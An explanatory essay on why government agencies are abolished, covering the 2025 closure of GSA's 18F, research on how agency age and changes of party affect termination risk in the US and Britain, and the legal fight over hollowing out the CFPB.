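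GSA had set up 18F administratively and charged client agencies for its work. By February 2025 the rate was $250 an hour. Its staff varied from several dozen to well over 100. A GSA employee said 18F had about 85 staff when it closed, while two of those laid off told Nextgov/FCW it had about 90. All of them were in the top two grades of the main federal pay scale, which made the team expensive for its size.

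In its early years 18F broke federal regulations and GSA's own procedures, according to several audits by the agency's inspector general. It also cost GSA more than it earned in fees. In 2023 the inspector general found that 18F had misled agencies about Login.gov, a service that lets people sign in to government websites. 18F had told them that Login.gov met the federal standard for verifying identity, when it never had.

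Federal News Network reports that GSA tried to fix the problems after each critical audit, and that 18F had regained some of its clients' trust over about four years. 18F helped the Internal Revenue Service build Direct File, a free online tax filing service that expanded from 12 states in 2024 to 25 in 2025. Former staff say that demand for 18F's help far exceeded its capacity and that its work "mostly paid for itself", though they had an interest in saying so.

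### The closure

Stephen Ehikian became acting head of GSA on January 22, 2025. Two days later the administration put Thomas Shedd, who had worked at Tesla for eight years, in charge of the division that contained 18F. Conflict began almost at once, according to *Appeal of Terminations and Request for Processing as Class Appeal* (2025), which former 18F staff filed with the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB). Ehikian closed a staff diversity group on January 26. Three days later, Shedd told some employees to attend interviews with people from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting initiative associated with Elon Musk. Most of the interviewers would not give their full names.

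On January 31 the Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, published an article that described 18F as one of the most left-wing units in government and named many of its LGBTQ+ staff. Musk reposted the article early on February 1 with the word "Deleted", although GSA had not yet closed the office. Newsday reports that he also responded to a post calling the team "far left" and complaining that Direct File "puts the government in charge" of preparing people's taxes. On February 10, Shedd asked for full access to the division's computer systems, and 18F staff objected that neither he nor the DOGE personnel had gone through the required security checks.

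The layoff notices were dated February 28, and Shedd's email reached staff early on March 1. He called 18F "non-critical" and cited the president's order for large-scale layoffs and a GSA memo about cutting "non-essential consulting". He added that the decision came with "explicit direction from the top levels" of the administration and GSA.

The official reason fits 18F poorly. GSA had defined non-essential consulting as contracts that only produced things like reports, research or coaching, whereas 18F also built working software. A financial reason is plausible, because the division's parent organisation was planning to halve its spending and 18F had lost money before. But closing a team that earns fees saves less than the team's payroll, because GSA also loses the fees. Former staff say 18F still had tens of millions of dollars of agreed work to complete.

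The closure was formally slower than the email suggested, because the notices gave staff 60 days before their employment ended. But GSA put everyone on administrative leave immediately, so the notice period protected their pay without keeping the projects going.

By then GSA had dismissed some of its probationary technology staff. All the employees covered by the appeal had more than a year of continuous service, some in term appointments and others in permanent ones. Neither probationary status nor retention standing could therefore have affected whether they were laid off. GSA had defined the competitive area as 18F alone. When staff asked for the retention register, they learned from an unsigned email that GSA had used the liquidation provision, under which it gave "no consideration" to standing.

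### The former staff's appeal

Five former employees filed the appeal on May 28, 2025, on behalf of themselves and about 80 colleagues. They want their jobs back, with back pay. They argue that GSA gave no valid reason for the layoff, drew the competitive area too narrowly and acted on orders from people with no authority over its staff. They also allege retaliation for their perceived politics, their support for diversity programmes and their objections to DOGE's access to sensitive data.

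The main practical complaint about the narrow competitive area is that it kept staff from competing for similar jobs elsewhere in GSA. Managers had moved 16 people out of 18F shortly before the closure, so other jobs did exist for some. According to the appeal, 11 of the 16 were white men. About a month after the layoff notices, 18F's parent organisation advertised jobs much like those it had abolished.

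These advertisements could matter legally. In *Losure* (1980), the MSPB held that an agency must prove it had a genuine management reason for a layoff and cannot use a sham reorganisation to get rid of particular people. In 1984 the board rejected an agency's claim that it was short of work, because the agency had been creating posts in the same division at the time. If GSA moved 18F's work to another office, the rules in 2025 could also have given employees a right to follow their work within the agency.

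GSA's best defence is that reorganisation is a permitted reason for a layoff, and a government may close an office because it dislikes what the office does. Closing 18F because of Direct File would be a policy choice of that kind, but it would be unlawful to close it because its staff seemed left-wing or had reported security violations. Musk's posts and the surrounding events contain evidence of both kinds of motive, and the board would have to decide which one explains the layoff.

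On March 1, 2026, a year after the closure, former staff writing as 18F (2026) said the appeal was still "working its way through" the MSPB, and no ruling has been reported since. OPM later took over layoff appeals, but under its guidance this case stays with the MSPB because GSA sent the notices before September 2, 2026. Many former staff already have new jobs in state and local government, companies and nonprofits, so GSA would have difficulty reassembling the team even if they won.

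### Why GSA could close 18F so easily

18F was nearly eleven years old when it was closed, so its youth does not explain much about the closure. It had also survived two changes of party in the White House, in 2017 and 2021. The first Trump administration kept it for four years, even though it was younger then, its financial and management problems were more recent, and it also had no statute.

That comparison suggests that political hostility was the main reason for the 2025 closure. Shedd told staff that no other programme in the division was affected for the time being, which also suggests that the decision was specifically about 18F. The evidence is not conclusive, because GSA was making deep cuts and might have closed 18F eventually. But general cost-cutting does not explain well why a fee-earning team was the first in its division to be closed, four weeks after Musk had announced that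 it was gone.

The decision was easy to carry out because no statute required 18F's work, so nobody could ask a court to order GSA to continue it. With a statute, the administration might still have laid off most of the staff, but it would have had to explain who would do the work Congress required.

18F's small size also made it easier to close. GSA could put the whole office in one competitive area and close it with a single round of notices. Laying off several thousand people overnight would have been harder. 18F's clients were mostly other federal agencies, whose leaders answered to the same president and were unlikely to defend it.

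Short appointments probably mattered least. GSA could have shrunk 18F without a layoff by letting term appointments expire, but that might have taken years and would not have removed the permanent staff. Once GSA decided to abolish every post, the type of appointment made no difference.

The second Trump administration kept the US Digital Service, another technology team that the Obama administration founded in 2014, but turned it into DOGE, as Nextgov/FCW reports. Some of its earlier staff were fired or resigned in protest.

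## Whether young agencies are abolished more often

A single case like 18F cannot show whether young agencies are generally at greater risk. Political scientists have studied the question by recording when hundreds of agencies began and ended, then estimating the termination hazard, which is the probability that politicians abolish an agency in a given year if it has survived until then.

The last condition matters. Suppose a government creates 100 agencies, closes 10 in their first year and closes 9 in their second. The number of closures falls, but the hazard is 10 percent in both years, because only 90 agencies remained at the start of the second. If n(t) agencies reach age t and d(t) of them end during the following year, the hazard is

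h(t) = d(t) / n(t)

Young agencies are abolished more often, in the sense that matters here, only if h(t) is higher when t is small.

### Three predictions about age

The traditional view is that agencies are less likely to be abolished as they get older. Anthony Downs argued this in 1967, and Theodore Lowi later made much the same claim. On this view, an agency gradually builds ties to the people it serves and the legislators who fund it, who then defend it. A new agency has few such allies, so it should be most at risk in its first year.

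Theories of agency design imply that young agencies should be abolished less often. In 1989 Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast, and separately Terry Moe, argued that politicians build protections into the agencies they create because they expect to lose power one day. The coalition that created the agency is also still in office at the start, so the risk of abolition should be lowest just after creation and rise as that coalition breaks up.

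Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, proposed that an agency's hazard of abolition starts low, rises to a peak and then falls. They reasoned that politicians cannot know in advance how well an agency will work, and that closing one is expensive and practically irreversible, so they wait for evidence before acting. Politicians have little evidence in an agency's first year, and after a decade or two they have already closed most of the agencies that disappointed them.

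### The learning model

In Carpenter and Lewis's model, an agency can hurt a politician in two ways. It can defect, meaning its officials act against the politician's wishes, or it can fail at something both the officials and the politician wanted done. An example of failure is the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which Congress abolished in 1989 after many of the savings and loan institutions it supervised collapsed.

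Politicians rarely see an agency's defections or failures, because news reports and constituents' complaints cover only a tiny fraction of its decisions. The model therefore treats both as Poisson processes, in which events occur at random and independently of one another, at a steady average rate. Each agency has its own rates, and its defection rate is the distance between the policy its officials prefer and the policy the politician prefers. The politician knows the rates for the average agency but has to learn a particular agency's rates from experience.

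Let Z(t) be the total cost to the politician of an agency's defections and failures by age t, and let λ be the yearly cost of an average agency. The politician keeps track of the excess:

S(t) = Z(t) − λt

The best strategy is to close the agency the first time S(t) rises above a threshold, which has two parts:

threshold = C + W

C is the cost of closing the agency, including severance pay, the disruption of moving its work elsewhere and any concessions needed to win over its defenders. W is the value of waiting for more evidence before doing something irreversible. Because W is positive, politicians tolerate some agencies for longer than C alone would justify.

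Suppose the average agency costs 2 units a year and the threshold is 10. An agency that costs 4 units a year builds up an excess of 2 a year and reaches the threshold after about five years. One that costs 3 takes about ten years. One that costs 1 falls further below the threshold every year and will probably never reach it.

In a mixed group of such agencies, few are abolished in their first year, because only a run of unusually expensive mistakes could push one past the threshold so soon. The hazard of abolition rises as the worst agencies reach the threshold, then falls because most of the remaining agencies cost less than average. It can fall this way even if no surviving agency improves or gains supporters.

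The model also predicts that agencies last longer when closing them is harder, for example when the government is short of money or when different parties control Congress and the presidency. Carpenter and Lewis found both patterns in American data. The result on deficits is surprising, since politicians usually present closures as a way to save money. It is also fragile, because it lost statistical significance in one of their models once they controlled for the number of new agencies created each year.

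A bigger limitation for studying political reversal is that the model describes a politician judging an agency she created. Opponents who voted against the agency may not need five years of evidence. The model can partly account for them, because a new government whose preferences are further from those of the agency's officials will count more of their decisions as defections. But it cannot represent a politician who has already promised to close the agency.

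Political parties can also draw different lessons from the same evidence. In 1950 and 1951 congressional investigators found that outsiders had improperly influenced loans by the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender. Both parties accepted that there was a problem, but Democrats wanted to reorganise the corporation under a single administrator, while Republicans wanted to abolish it.

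### How often American agencies end

Herbert Kaufman's evidence that agencies are nearly immortal came from comparing those that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973. Of 421 agencies, only 27 had ended. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) points out that this method misses every agency that began after 1923 and closed before 1973. Agencies that closed young are the most likely to be missing, so Kaufman's figures are of little use for judging whether young agencies are abolished more often. Kaufman also looked only at agencies inside executive departments, which may last longer than independent ones.

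Lewis avoided this bias by listing agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and following each one year by year. He took them from the United States Government Manual, an official directory with an appendix of terminated agencies. He left out advisory bodies, educational and research institutions, and offices too small for the Manual to list.

Of his 426 agencies, 251 ended, or 59 percent, although the paper reports 62 percent. The agencies were observed for a total of 6,550 years, so the average hazard was about 3.8 percent a year. If that hazard were constant over an agency's life, about 68 percent of agencies would last ten years and 46 percent would last twenty.

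Agencies that Congress created by statute faced about half the hazard of being abolished that agencies created by the executive branch did. Carpenter and Lewis later separated the executive-branch agencies by type. Agencies created by a department's order had about 68 percent of the hazard of those created by a president's executive order, and agencies created by statute had about 35 percent.

Statutory agencies may last longer for reasons beyond the fact that only Congress can abolish them. An agency that can win a majority in Congress at the start probably has broader support than one that a president creates alone, and might have lasted longer even without a statute. Kaufman found no difference between the two kinds, although his sample was poorly suited to finding one.

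Size seems to matter less than 18F's closure might suggest. Agencies with their own line in the federal budget, which Lewis used as a rough sign of size, did not clearly outlast others, and neither did agencies with larger budgets. But these measures don't account for how quickly an agency grew, so an agency that hired 2,000 people in a year looks the same in the data as one that hired them over a decade.

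### Changes of party

Lewis used a Cox proportional hazards model, which assumes that all agencies share an underlying hazard of abolition at each age and that particular circumstances multiply it. A president from a different party than the one in office when the agency began raised the hazard by about 67 percent. A change of party in the House of Representatives had no clear effect on its own.

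Lewis's most dramatic result concerns an agency created when one party held both Congress and the presidency, and now facing the other party in control of both. The paper reports that this raises the hazard by 236 percent. The figure seems to come from adding separate increases of about 51, 75 and 112 percent, with a small difference due to rounding. In a Cox model, however, effects multiply. Using all four relevant coefficients gives

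e^(−0.14 + 0.41 + 0.56 + 0.75) ≈ 4.9

so the hazard is about 4.9 times the baseline, an increase of roughly 385 percent.

That number also needs careful interpretation, because its baseline is an agency under divided government whose founding parties still hold the presidency and the House. An agency created under unified government cannot be in that position, since if its founding party still holds both, the government is unified. Unified government also raises the hazard whichever party is in charge, because a president and Congress of the same party can more easily agree on a reorganisation.

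A fairer comparison for such an agency is with the years when its founders were in full control. The same coefficients give these results:

| Who holds power now | Hazard relative to the paper's baseline | Hazard relative to founders in full control |
|---|---|---|
| Founders hold the presidency and the House | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Opponents hold only the presidency | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Opponents hold only the House | 0.9 | 0.5 |
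| Opponents hold both | 4.9 | 2.8 |

An agency is nearly three times as likely to end in a year when its opponents control everything as in a year when its founders do. But the estimated risk is no higher under a hostile president with a friendly House than under the founders. The estimates are imprecise, and the one for the House alone is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if abolition usually needs cooperation between the branches. It gives no reassurance about dismissals, which a president's appointees can carry out without Congress.

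Lewis repeated the analysis using measures of ideology instead of party labels, and again found that change in one branch mattered mainly when the other branch had changed in the same way. He estimates that agencies created under one party's unified control are about 20 percent less likely to survive ten years if they operate under the other party's unified control. This estimate assumes that the other party keeps unified control for the whole decade, which rarely happens in the United States.

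Party is a crude measure of hostility to an agency. Lewis assumed that each party is more likely to close agencies created under the other, but many agencies have no partisan enemies. Averaging them with the contested ones probably understates the danger to an agency that the opposition campaigned against. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics, a contested agency, had angered members of Congress with its cotton price forecasts and Southern conservatives with a survey of a Mississippi community, and the Farm Bureau Federation had consistently opposed it. After Eisenhower took office in 1953, his agriculture secretary closed the agency and divided its work between two other parts of the department.

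However, hostility played little part in many of the endings in the data. Agencies were about two and a half times as likely to end during wars, when presidents rearranged the government to support the military effort.

### The first years of an agency's life

Lewis's 2002 paper left open how the hazard changes with an agency's age. Carpenter and Lewis studied this question using a revised version of the same data. They excluded agencies that were meant to be temporary, which left 398 agencies, of which 227 had ended.

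Their most flexible test estimated a separate effect for each of an agency's first 20 years, after allowing for party control, the economy, war and how the agency was created. The odds of ending were about twice as high in years 2 and 5 as in year 1, and a little lower than that in years 3 and 4. If that is right, the first year is one of the safer ones, contrary to what Downs claimed.

The evidence for this early rise is weak, though. Carpenter and Lewis compared year 1 with year 5 using a Wald test, which measures how large a difference is relative to its uncertainty. The result was 2.71, below the 3.84 needed to meet the usual 5 percent standard. If agencies faced the same risk of abolition in both years, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Counting only a rise as evidence, because the theory predicts one, would halve that to about 5 percent. But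 year 5 attracted attention because its estimate was high, which makes any comparison with it look stronger than it is.

The later decline has better support, since the hazard in year 5 was significantly higher than in years 9, 10, 13, 14 and 16. The decline was uneven, with estimates for years 12, 18 and 19 close to the early peak. The year 19 estimate was the highest of all, although it was based on the few agencies that had lasted that long.

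Carpenter and Lewis also fitted smooth curves to the data. One, the log-logistic, rises and then falls if its shape parameter is below 1, and falls throughout if it is above 1. They estimated the parameter at 0.74, with a standard error of 0.05. This estimate is much firmer evidence against a hazard that only falls, but the curve cannot represent one that only rises. A more flexible curve gave a similar humped shape.

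The paper gives different ages for when the risk of abolition peaks: five years in the abstract, somewhere between five and twelve in the smooth curves, and twelve in the conclusion. The safest reading is that an agency's first year is probably less dangerous than the next several, and that agencies that survive their second decade are in less danger than they were in their first decade.

The pattern for staff is nearly the reverse. The share of staff who are exposed is highest in an agency's first year, when the hazard of abolition seems to be low. If the government changed that year, the agency would therefore be more likely to lose its recruits than to be abolished.

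### The first change of president

A peak in years 2 to 5 may well reflect the electoral calendar. Between 1946 and 1997 the presidency changed party in 1953, 1961, 1969, 1977, 1981 and 1993. An agency created at a random time between 1946 and 1993 would have waited a little over four years on average for the next change, which would put it in its fifth year.

Carpenter and Lewis anticipated this objection and controlled for changes of party in the House and the presidency. The humped shape remained, so party change as they measured it does not account for all of it. But they did not control for a president's first year, which Lewis had done in 2002. New presidents of either party like to reorganise, and Lewis's estimates suggested that the hazard rises by about 20 percent in that year, although the evidence was marginal. This effect alone could end an agency at about age four if it was created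 at the start of the previous presidential term.

Carpenter and Lewis acknowledge that the shape of the curve cannot show why the hazard rises and falls. The hazard might rise because the founding coalition weakens, then fall because the agency has found new allies. This explanation combines the design theorists' argument with Downs's and predicts the same hump as the learning model. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing whether closures tend to follow scandals and failures or elections. Carpenter and Lewis suggested collecting data on scandals and congressional hearings for this purpose but did not run this test themselves.

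### British agencies

Lewis found that agencies in the United States were most at risk when an opposing party controlled both the executive and the legislature. In Britain, this happens whenever the other party wins a majority in the House of Commons. If the American pattern held in Britain, few agencies would outlast the governments that created them.

In *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, Greasley and Hanretty (2014) followed 723 arm's-length bodies (public organisations that ministers do not direct day to day) from 1985 to 2008, and 420 of them ended. A body's average chance of ending in a given year was about 7.4 percent, roughly double Lewis's American figure, though Greasley and Hanretty counted mergers and many reorganisations as endings.

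Yet they found almost no effect of political turnover. They placed each government on a left–right scale using its annual budget speeches, then measured how far the current government was from the one that had created each body. A typical increase in that distance (one standard deviation) multiplied the hazard of abolition by 1.001. The plausible range runs from about 0.89 to 1.12, so a large effect of the kind they measured is unlikely.

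Greasley and Hanretty suggest several explanations. British governments may not build their own preferences into agencies as American politicians do. Each party may hold back because it expects the other to retaliate. Or agencies may adapt to new ministers well enough that ministers don't need to close them. An agency could then survive while abandoning the policy its founders wanted.

The governing party changed only once between 1985 and 2008, when Labour replaced the Conservatives in 1997. Budget speeches also capture shifts within each party's time in office, but a single change of party is weak evidence that such changes do not matter.

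Regulators' hazard of abolition was about half that of bodies whose main purpose was to represent consumers or other groups. Greasley and Hanretty argue that governments keep regulators because investors need to believe the rules will last. They could not show that regulators outlast bodies created to give expert advice or make impartial decisions, because the estimates overlapped.

Bodies were more likely to be abolished under governments further to the right, at least when public debt was not unusually high. In the American data, agencies were also more likely to be abolished under Republican presidents, whichever party had created them. Some abolitions that look like revenge on the other party may therefore reflect a general preference for smaller government.

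James, Petrovsky and colleagues reached a different conclusion about turnover in *The Politics of Agency Death*, which studied British executive agencies from 1989 to 2012. These agencies deliver services on behalf of ministers' departments. Ministers tended to close agencies created by earlier ministers, especially those that got a lot of media attention. Agencies that relied less on government funding were somewhat less likely to be closed.

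The two results are compatible. Greasley and Hanretty excluded executive agencies and looked for the effect of ideological distance between governments, whereas James and colleagues also looked at changes of individual minister. Ministers change much more often than governments, and a new minister from the same party may want to reorganise a predecessor's agency to make a mark, even without any ideological disagreement.

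James and colleagues also found that missing performance targets did not make an agency more likely to close, and that replacement agencies performed no better than the ones they replaced. These findings are some evidence against the learning model, in which politicians close agencies because they have learned that those agencies do badly. They do not refute it, because Carpenter and Lewis were concerned with failures that become public, and a missed target may never be reported. But if ministers were learning mainly about quality, closures should have had some relationship with performance.

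### The British review of 2010

The most direct British evidence on age comes from a 2010 review in which the coalition government of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats examined 901 public bodies and announced which it would keep. O'Leary (2015), in *Agency termination in the UK*, tested whether a body's age, its type or the party that had created it predicted the government's decision.

Older bodies were somewhat more likely to survive, which fits Downs, but the effect was small. Bodies created under Labour were no less likely to survive than those created under the Conservatives, after controlling for age and type. The strongest predictor was whether a body was an advisory panel. These panels were almost five times less likely to survive than other bodies. Most had no staff or offices of their own, so they were cheap to close, and they had few clients who might protest.

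The finding on party is less reassuring than it looks, because Labour had governed from 1997 until the review and so had created every body less than about 13 years old. This makes it very hard to separate the effect of a body's age from the effect of its having been created by a rival party. If the coalition had singled out Labour's recent creations, the figures would have shown some of that hostility as an effect of age.

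Age is also difficult to measure. O'Leary dated each body from the creation of its current form, so the Child Maintenance and Enforcement Commission is dated to 2008 even though it took over many of the functions and staff of the older Child Support Agency. Bodies that governments reorganise often will therefore always look young. If governments also tend to close these bodies, being young will appear to raise the risk of abolition more than it does.

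His study covers the government's proposals, not their outcome. By January 2012 the government had closed 56 of the 192 bodies it had said would cease to be public bodies. The National Audit Office put the cost of the whole programme at more than £830 million, about twice the original estimate, which supports Carpenter and Lewis's assumption that closing agencies is expensive.

### Endings in which the work continues

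Researchers disagree about which events count as the end of an agency. After winning Congress in 1994, Republicans targeted three science agencies in the Interior Department. They eliminated the Bureau of Mines, its staff and most of its functions. They also ended the National Biological Service as a separate agency, but most of its people and work moved to the US Geological Survey, the third target, which survived. Under Lewis's rules, an agency is terminated if it disappears completely, or if its name, location and functions all change. A change of name alone does not count, nor does the transfer of a whole agency to a new parent.

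Greasley and Hanretty used a wider definition of agency death because they were interested in reputation. In 2003 the British government replaced the Independent Television Commission with Ofcom, a new regulator that also took over the work of four other bodies. Greasley and Hanretty counted this as the end of the commission, since broadcasters could no longer assume that the regulator would behave as before. O'Leary counted most proposed mergers as survival. British studies can therefore classify the same merger differently, and the difference between British and American hazards may be due as much to definitions as to politics.

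The federal government often closes agencies but seldom gives up the responsibilities that Congress assigned to them, as Lewis and Carpenter both emphasise. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways and road haulage, it created the Surface Transportation Board to take over the remaining functions. In 1996, when Republicans wanted to abolish the Energy Department, the energy secretary told Congress that most of the department's programmes would continue even if it closed. She had an interest in defending her department, but her argument matches what usually happens.

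The British review followed the same pattern. *Finally recognising the value of quangos* (Dommett 2015) found that the coalition had reduced the number of public bodies but ended relatively few of their functions, and called the result "bureau-shuffling". None of the studies of agency lifetimes measured how long policies last, so they cannot show how much longer policies last than agencies. But reading Lewis's 59 percent as the share of government activities that ended within the period would be a serious mistake.

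A government can make important changes to a function without ending it. As Lewis argues, an agency's place in the government affects who can influence it and therefore what it does. Labour set up Britain's Food Standards Agency in 2000 after a series of food scares. Newspapers reported in 2010 that the new coalition might abolish it, but the government kept the agency and moved its responsibilities for food labelling and authenticity to departments run by ministers. When companies were later found to be selling horse meat as beef, the National Audit Office linked the scandal to those changes.

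An agency that was deeply cut but never formally abolished counts as a survivor in the American hazard figures. Carpenter and Lewis chose this approach partly because such cases were rare and because deep budget cuts often came shortly before formal abolition, but their data end in 1997.

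## An agency kept in law but stripped of staff: the CFPB

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, would count as a survivor in figures like those. Congress has never repealed the law that created it, and it still had 1,174 employees in March 2026. But it has been largely inoperable since Trump returned to office and put his budget director, Russell Vought, in charge, according to AP's *Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson* (2026). Much of its recent activity has been undoing its own earlier work.

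### Hollowing out and changes of priority

An agency stripped of its staff, unlike an abolished one, keeps its legal duties but lacks the people to perform them. A later government can therefore rebuild it without new legislation, although it has to recruit and train staff again.

An ordinary change of priorities can look like hollowing out from the outside. New leaders of a regulator often bring fewer cases, delay rules they dislike and leave vacancies unfilled, and the law usually allows all of this. But the agency can still perform every duty in its statute, and its next head can restore the old priorities by issuing new instructions. At a hollowed-out agency, new instructions would achieve little because too few people remain to follow them.

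Staff numbers alone do not show which of these has happened, since an agency may have had more people than it needed. How its leaders made the cuts is better evidence. Leaders who only want a smaller agency will normally work out which staff it needs for its statutory duties before deciding how many to dismiss. They have little reason to stop required work along with optional work, or to delete data that costs almost nothing to keep.

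Outsiders may struggle to check this, because an agency's public statements can differ from its internal instructions. At the CFPB they differed so much that the judge needed hundreds of internal documents and two days of testimony to establish what was happening.

### Creation, growth and funding

Congress created the bureau in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, after the financial crisis. Until then, several federal agencies had shared the job of protecting borrowers, and most were mainly concerned with keeping banks solvent. The bureau opened in July 2011 and had about 660 staff by that autumn, some of them transferred from older regulators. It had about 970 a year later and more than 1,300 by the autumn of 2013, when more than a quarter of its staff had been there for less than a year and about half for less than two.

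In those years a hostile government could have dismissed the most people quickly, but President Obama, who had signed the Act, stayed in office until January 2017. By then the bureau had almost stopped growing. The president could not then dismiss the bureau's director without cause, and the director stayed until November 2017.

The bureau draws its funding from the Federal Reserve, so it does not depend on annual appropriations from Congress. Each quarter, its director requests the amount the director considers reasonably necessary, up to a cap. The Act originally set the cap at 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for wage growth.

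Critics object that this money is unaccountable. Congress normally disciplines an agency through its yearly budget, but it gave up that means of control over the bureau. The Federal Reserve normally passes its profits to the Treasury, so the public pays for the bureau indirectly. Business groups also complain of overreach. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Support for the Nomination of Brian Johnson to be the Director* (2026) calls for predictable rules, cost-benefit analysis and "foundational structural reform", though it does not ask for abolition.

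The bureau's defenders cite the money it has returned to consumers. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who first proposed such an agency, puts the total at more than $21 billion in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on Trump Nomination of Brian Johnson to be CFPB Director* (2026). They also note that the main bank regulators are funded outside annual appropriations, because a regulator that needs a yearly vote is exposed to lobbying by the firms it oversees.

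The $21 billion total covers refunds and other relief, but not the cost of complying with the bureau's rules or any abuses those rules deterred. The complaint about funding is serious, but the Supreme Court rejected a constitutional challenge to it 7–2 in 2024. Congress could also change the funding formula whenever it had the votes, as it did in 2025.

### The shutdown attempt of February 2025

*En Banc Brief of Plaintiffs-Appellees* (Gupta, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed account of what Vought did. The brief argues for one side, the employees' union and other plaintiffs, but it relies mainly on findings of fact by Judge Amy Berman Jackson. All three appeals judges who first reviewed her findings let them stand, including the two who ruled for the government.

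Vought became acting director on Friday, February 7. On Monday he told all staff and contractors to "stand down from performing any work task", and the bureau set up a tip line for reporting anyone who kept working. On Tuesday he ordered the cancellation of nearly all its contracts, including every contract in the divisions that handle complaints, supervision and enforcement. The bureau dismissed all its probationary employees that day and everyone on a term appointment two days later, citing the stop-work order as a justification both times.

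That Thursday, after talking to Vought, two DOGE officials ordered the bureau to eliminate more than 1,000 posts by the next day. Adam Martinez, the chief operating officer, asked OPM to let the bureau give only 30 days' notice. The bureau would first dismiss about 1,200 people, cutting whole offices and divisions at a time. The rest would stay to close the agency and then lose their jobs.

News of the plan leaked that night, and the plaintiffs, led by the National Treasury Employees Union (NTEU), asked for an emergency order. The government agreed to a temporary order that barred it from firing staff without cause or deleting data while Jackson considered the case.

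Most of the bureau's staff probably kept their jobs that week because the bureau was no longer new. Vought could remove probationary and term employees in a day, but the others had fuller protection, so he needed a reduction in force to dismiss them. The court intervened before the notices went out. In the autumn of 2013, he might have dismissed several hundred recent recruits before any judge was involved.

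The government told Jackson that it was not trying to close the bureau, and it never argued that it could lawfully do so. In a written declaration, Martinez described the new leaders as committed to the bureau's statutory duties. After employees contradicted him, he conceded their account was "not inaccurate" but said the attempt to close the bureau had been confined to the first week. Just before the hearing, other officials sent emails that appeared to restart some of the bureau's work.

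Jackson did not believe the emails. Officials had privately told some of the reactivated staff to stand down, and others had no tools or colleagues to work with. The layoff team was still meeting, and Martinez was telling staff that the bureau was only waiting for the court's order to end. Jackson concluded that the defendants had "absolutely no intention of operating the CFPB at all".

### The injunction and the April layoff notices

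On March 28, 2025, Jackson issued a preliminary injunction, an order meant to preserve the bureau until she decided the case. It reversed the steps Vought had taken and barred mass dismissals, general work stoppages, data deletion and wholesale contract cancellations.

On April 11 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, loosened the ban on dismissals, allowing the bureau to lay people off if it first made a "particularized assessment" that it could still perform its statutory duties without them. Within days the bureau sent layoff notices to 1,483 employees, about 90 percent of its staff, and told them they would lose access to its computer systems the next day. The layoffs would have left about 200 people, according to Michigan Public's *CFPB staff layoffs can proceed, appeals court rules* (2025).

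The bureau's own chief operating officer and chief information officer agreed that it could not have kept running even for 60 days. On April 28 the appeals court restored the full ban on its own initiative. The episode shows the risk of relying on conditions that an agency's leaders apply to themselves. It is very hard to believe that anyone could have properly assessed the work of 1,483 people in the time available.

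### Whether anyone can sue over a shutdown

On August 15, 2025, a D.C. Circuit panel ruled two to one for the government. The majority held that the employees' claims had to go through the special channel for federal employment disputes, and that the other plaintiffs had no legal means of challenging a shutdown as a whole. Neither judge in the majority defended closing the bureau.

One of the plaintiffs' two claims rested directly on the Constitution, and the government answered it by citing *Dalton v. Specter* (1994). In that case, shipyard workers challenged the closure of military bases under a statute that let the president close them. The Supreme Court held that an official does not violate the Constitution merely by exceeding a power granted by statute.

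The plaintiffs replied that their case was more like *Youngstown* (1952), in which President Truman had seized steel mills without statutory authority. No statute lets the executive close the CFPB, so in their view Vought had acted without any power, rather than misusing one he had. But an agency head does have the power to dismiss staff, cancel contracts and set priorities, so the government can describe a shutdown as many such decisions. A court then has to decide at what point those decisions together amount to something the head has no power to do.

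The other claim relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts review a "final agency action" (a completed decision with legal consequences) but not supervise how an agency runs its programmes in general. The government said that the supposed decision to close the bureau was abstract and unwritten. Gupta and colleagues replied that an agency cannot escape review by leaving a decision unwritten, and that the stop-work order had been written down anyway.

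Jackson had accepted the plaintiffs' version because they were challenging a single decision to stop everything, not how the bureau used its discretion. This reasoning works well against a total shutdown but would help much less against a director who cuts the agency by half, keeps a few people in every division and justifies the cuts as efficiency.

The panel left the injunction in force while the plaintiffs sought a rehearing. In December 2025 the full court agreed to rehear the case and vacated the August judgment, as Law & Crime reports. The court has still not decided whether anyone can sue over the closure of an agency.

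### Attempts to cut off the money

The bureau does not depend on an annual appropriation, which protects it from an unfriendly vote in Congress. But it receives money only when its director requests it, so a hostile director can also stop the funding by not asking. Mick Mulvaney, the acting director in Trump's first term, requested nothing for one quarter in 2018. In February 2025 Vought told the Federal Reserve that the bureau did not need its next payment because it had about $700 million in hand.

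Congress then lowered the cap in July 2025 from 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 expenses to 6.5 percent, a cut of 46 percent. Senate Republicans had first proposed cutting it to zero in that year's budget bill, but the Senate's parliamentarian advised that this broke the rules for bills that can pass with a simple majority.

Vought still wanted to close the bureau, and in October he told the press that he expected to succeed "within the next two, three months". In November the government told Jackson that the bureau would stop operating in early 2026 because it would run out of money.

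The argument depended on the Dodd-Frank Act's requirement that the bureau's money come from the "combined earnings" of the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Reserve had been making losses since 2022 because it was paying banks more interest than it received on its own bonds. On November 7, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the government on the law, concluded that the Act therefore barred Vought from requesting more money, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Can Stop Vought's Latest Bid to Defund CFPB, Union Says* (2025).

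The government read "earnings" as profit, which would mean the Federal Reserve had nothing to transfer to the bureau. If the word means income, the Federal Reserve had plenty to transfer, because it was still receiving well over $100 billion a year in interest. Ordinary English allows both meanings. But the Federal Reserve had kept paying the bureau through roughly three years of losses, and under the government's reading a rise in interest rates could close a regulator that Congress had meant to be permanent.

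Jackson rejected the argument at the end of December. She held that Vought and the Office of Legal Counsel were using it to get around her injunction instead of letting the courts decide the case, according to Fortune (2025). After she made clear that choosing not to request money would not excuse a breach of the injunction, Vought asked the Federal Reserve for funds and received them.

### The 2026 plan and its two baselines

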